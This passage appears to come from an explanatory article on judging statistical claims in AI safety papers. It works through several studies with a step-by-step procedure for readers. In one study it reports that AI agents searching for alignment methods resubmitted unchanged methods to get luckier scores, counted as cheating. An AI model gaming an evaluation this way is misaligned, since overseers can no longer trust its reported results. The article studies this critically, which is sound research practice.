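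The paper's use of seeds in its controls is less convincing. For 12 of the datasets, it trained a control on harmless answers to the same prompts with the same seed, and it argues that training randomness therefore can't explain a difference between the two. This holds only if sharing a seed stops the two runs from diverging by chance, which the earlier evidence on rounding errors makes doubtful. The controls as a group scored near zero, which is much better evidence against training randomness as the explanation.

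The number of runs is hardest to establish in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, because it has runs inside runs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. In one search, a team of agents usually proposed at least 150 methods, each of which produced one trained model. "Run" often means a whole search, and the right sample size depends on the claim:

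- **Do searches go better if they start from a human researcher's idea?** The study ran 30 searches with such an idea and 30 without, and calculated intervals across searches. The search is the unit of assignment here, so these are the right intervals. The two groups did about equally well, but showing that human ideas make no difference would take an equivalence test.
- **Are the agents' methods better than the human ideas?** The study trained each human idea with three seeds. An agent's method got its score from one submitted model, and the reported score is the best of the whole search. Chen and colleagues say that this biases it upwards.
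- **Do the agents' methods improve on the untrained model?** For all ten problems, the top method scored better than the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. If each method were as likely to do harm as good, that would happen about once in 1,000 tries. Ten different problems with one training run each are good evidence for the general claim, though not for the size of any one improvement.
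- **Which parts of the search matter?** To find out, the study removed one part at a time, with a single search per condition. The scores differed by about 6 to 9 points, but the paper reports that repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than that. These comparisons are only suggestive.

The bias in the second comparison could be large. For sycophancy, the best of 221 agent-proposed methods closed 26% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and the best human idea closed 12%. If all 221 methods were exactly as good as that human idea, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them would typically score about 26%. The methods surely weren't all equally good, so this is a rough upper limit on the effect of luck. Some agents tried to exploit this luck by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better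 score, which one of them described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Such resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that were caught and excluded.

These papers are examples, and four of them can't show how common each practice is.

### A procedure for readers

1. **Count the independent runs in each arm.** Find what received the intervention as a whole and how many times the researchers repeated it. The answer is often in an appendix. Check what "seed" and "run" mean, and treat checkpoints, responses and repeated evaluations of one model as measurements of the same run.
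2. **Find out what the error bars cover.** If the caption doesn't say, calculate the standard error for independent scores, √(p(1−p)/n). An error bar of about that size can't include much variation between runs. A longer one may allow for related prompts, so it doesn't prove that the researchers counted runs.
3. **If the paper gives run-level rates, redo the test with them.** A t-test takes a few minutes.
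4. **If it doesn't, ask the authors for them, or try a plausible spread.** Work out the run-to-run standard deviation at which the result would lose significance, and compare it with measured values for similar behaviours and training methods.

The experiments on withheld skills are a short example of the third step. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* trained two 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, without letting them learn from the words that state a country's capital. It then restored this part of the training at several checkpoints. The figures below are the amount of data each model needed to learn the capitals, as a percentage of what a model needs from scratch.

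| Training step when the data returned | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 5,793 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| 8,192 | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

To check whether the cost falls as training goes on, a reader can fit a straight line to all six points, with both the cost and the step on logarithmic scales. The slope is −3.3, with a standard error of 0.56, so the cost falls about tenfold each time the number of steps doubles. If the six points were independent, there would be four degrees of freedom and the p-value would be 0.004.

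But there are only two runs. Fitting a line to each gives slopes of −2.8 and −3.9. Their average is still −3.3, and its standard error is again 0.56, but two slopes provide very little information about how much slopes vary. With only one degree of freedom, the cut-off is 12.7 standard errors instead of 2.8, and the p-value is 0.11.

The paper estimates the relation from the 27 smaller runs and uses the two large models as a check. The large models' costs were between 0.28 and 1.45 times those predicted from the smaller runs. This is reasonable support for the relation, though the smaller runs are better evidence for it.

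The fourth step is necessary for *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned models on answers that are harmless in context, such as factual descriptions of animals jumping from cliffs, and found that the models then gave people more dangerous advice. They repeated each experiment with three seeds but reported only the averages.

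Llama-3-8B's rate of misaligned answers to questions about physical safety rose from 20.9% before fine-tuning to 27.2% after. All three runs start from the same model, so only the second figure varies between runs, and the standard error is σ/√3. The rise of 6.3 points is significant if σ is below about 5.6 points. The spreads described earlier include about 4 points for fulfilling harmful requests and 18.5 for admitting failure, so the rise may or may not be significant. On questions about gender equality, the same model's rate rose from 3.4% to 51.1% after fine-tuning on examples such as choosing farm animals by sex. That increase would be significant even if σ were 40 points.

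The physical safety result looks stronger with a better control. Bakman and colleagues also tested the versions of Llama-3-8B they had fine-tuned on the other two harmless datasets, which gave misaligned answers to the physical safety questions only 11.7% and 10.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on unrelated data evidently lowered the rate, so the comparison with the untrained model understated the effect. The difference is 15.5 points when measured against the 11.7%. Both arms of this comparison vary between runs, which raises the standard error to σ√(2/3), but the difference remains significant for any σ below about 9.7 points.
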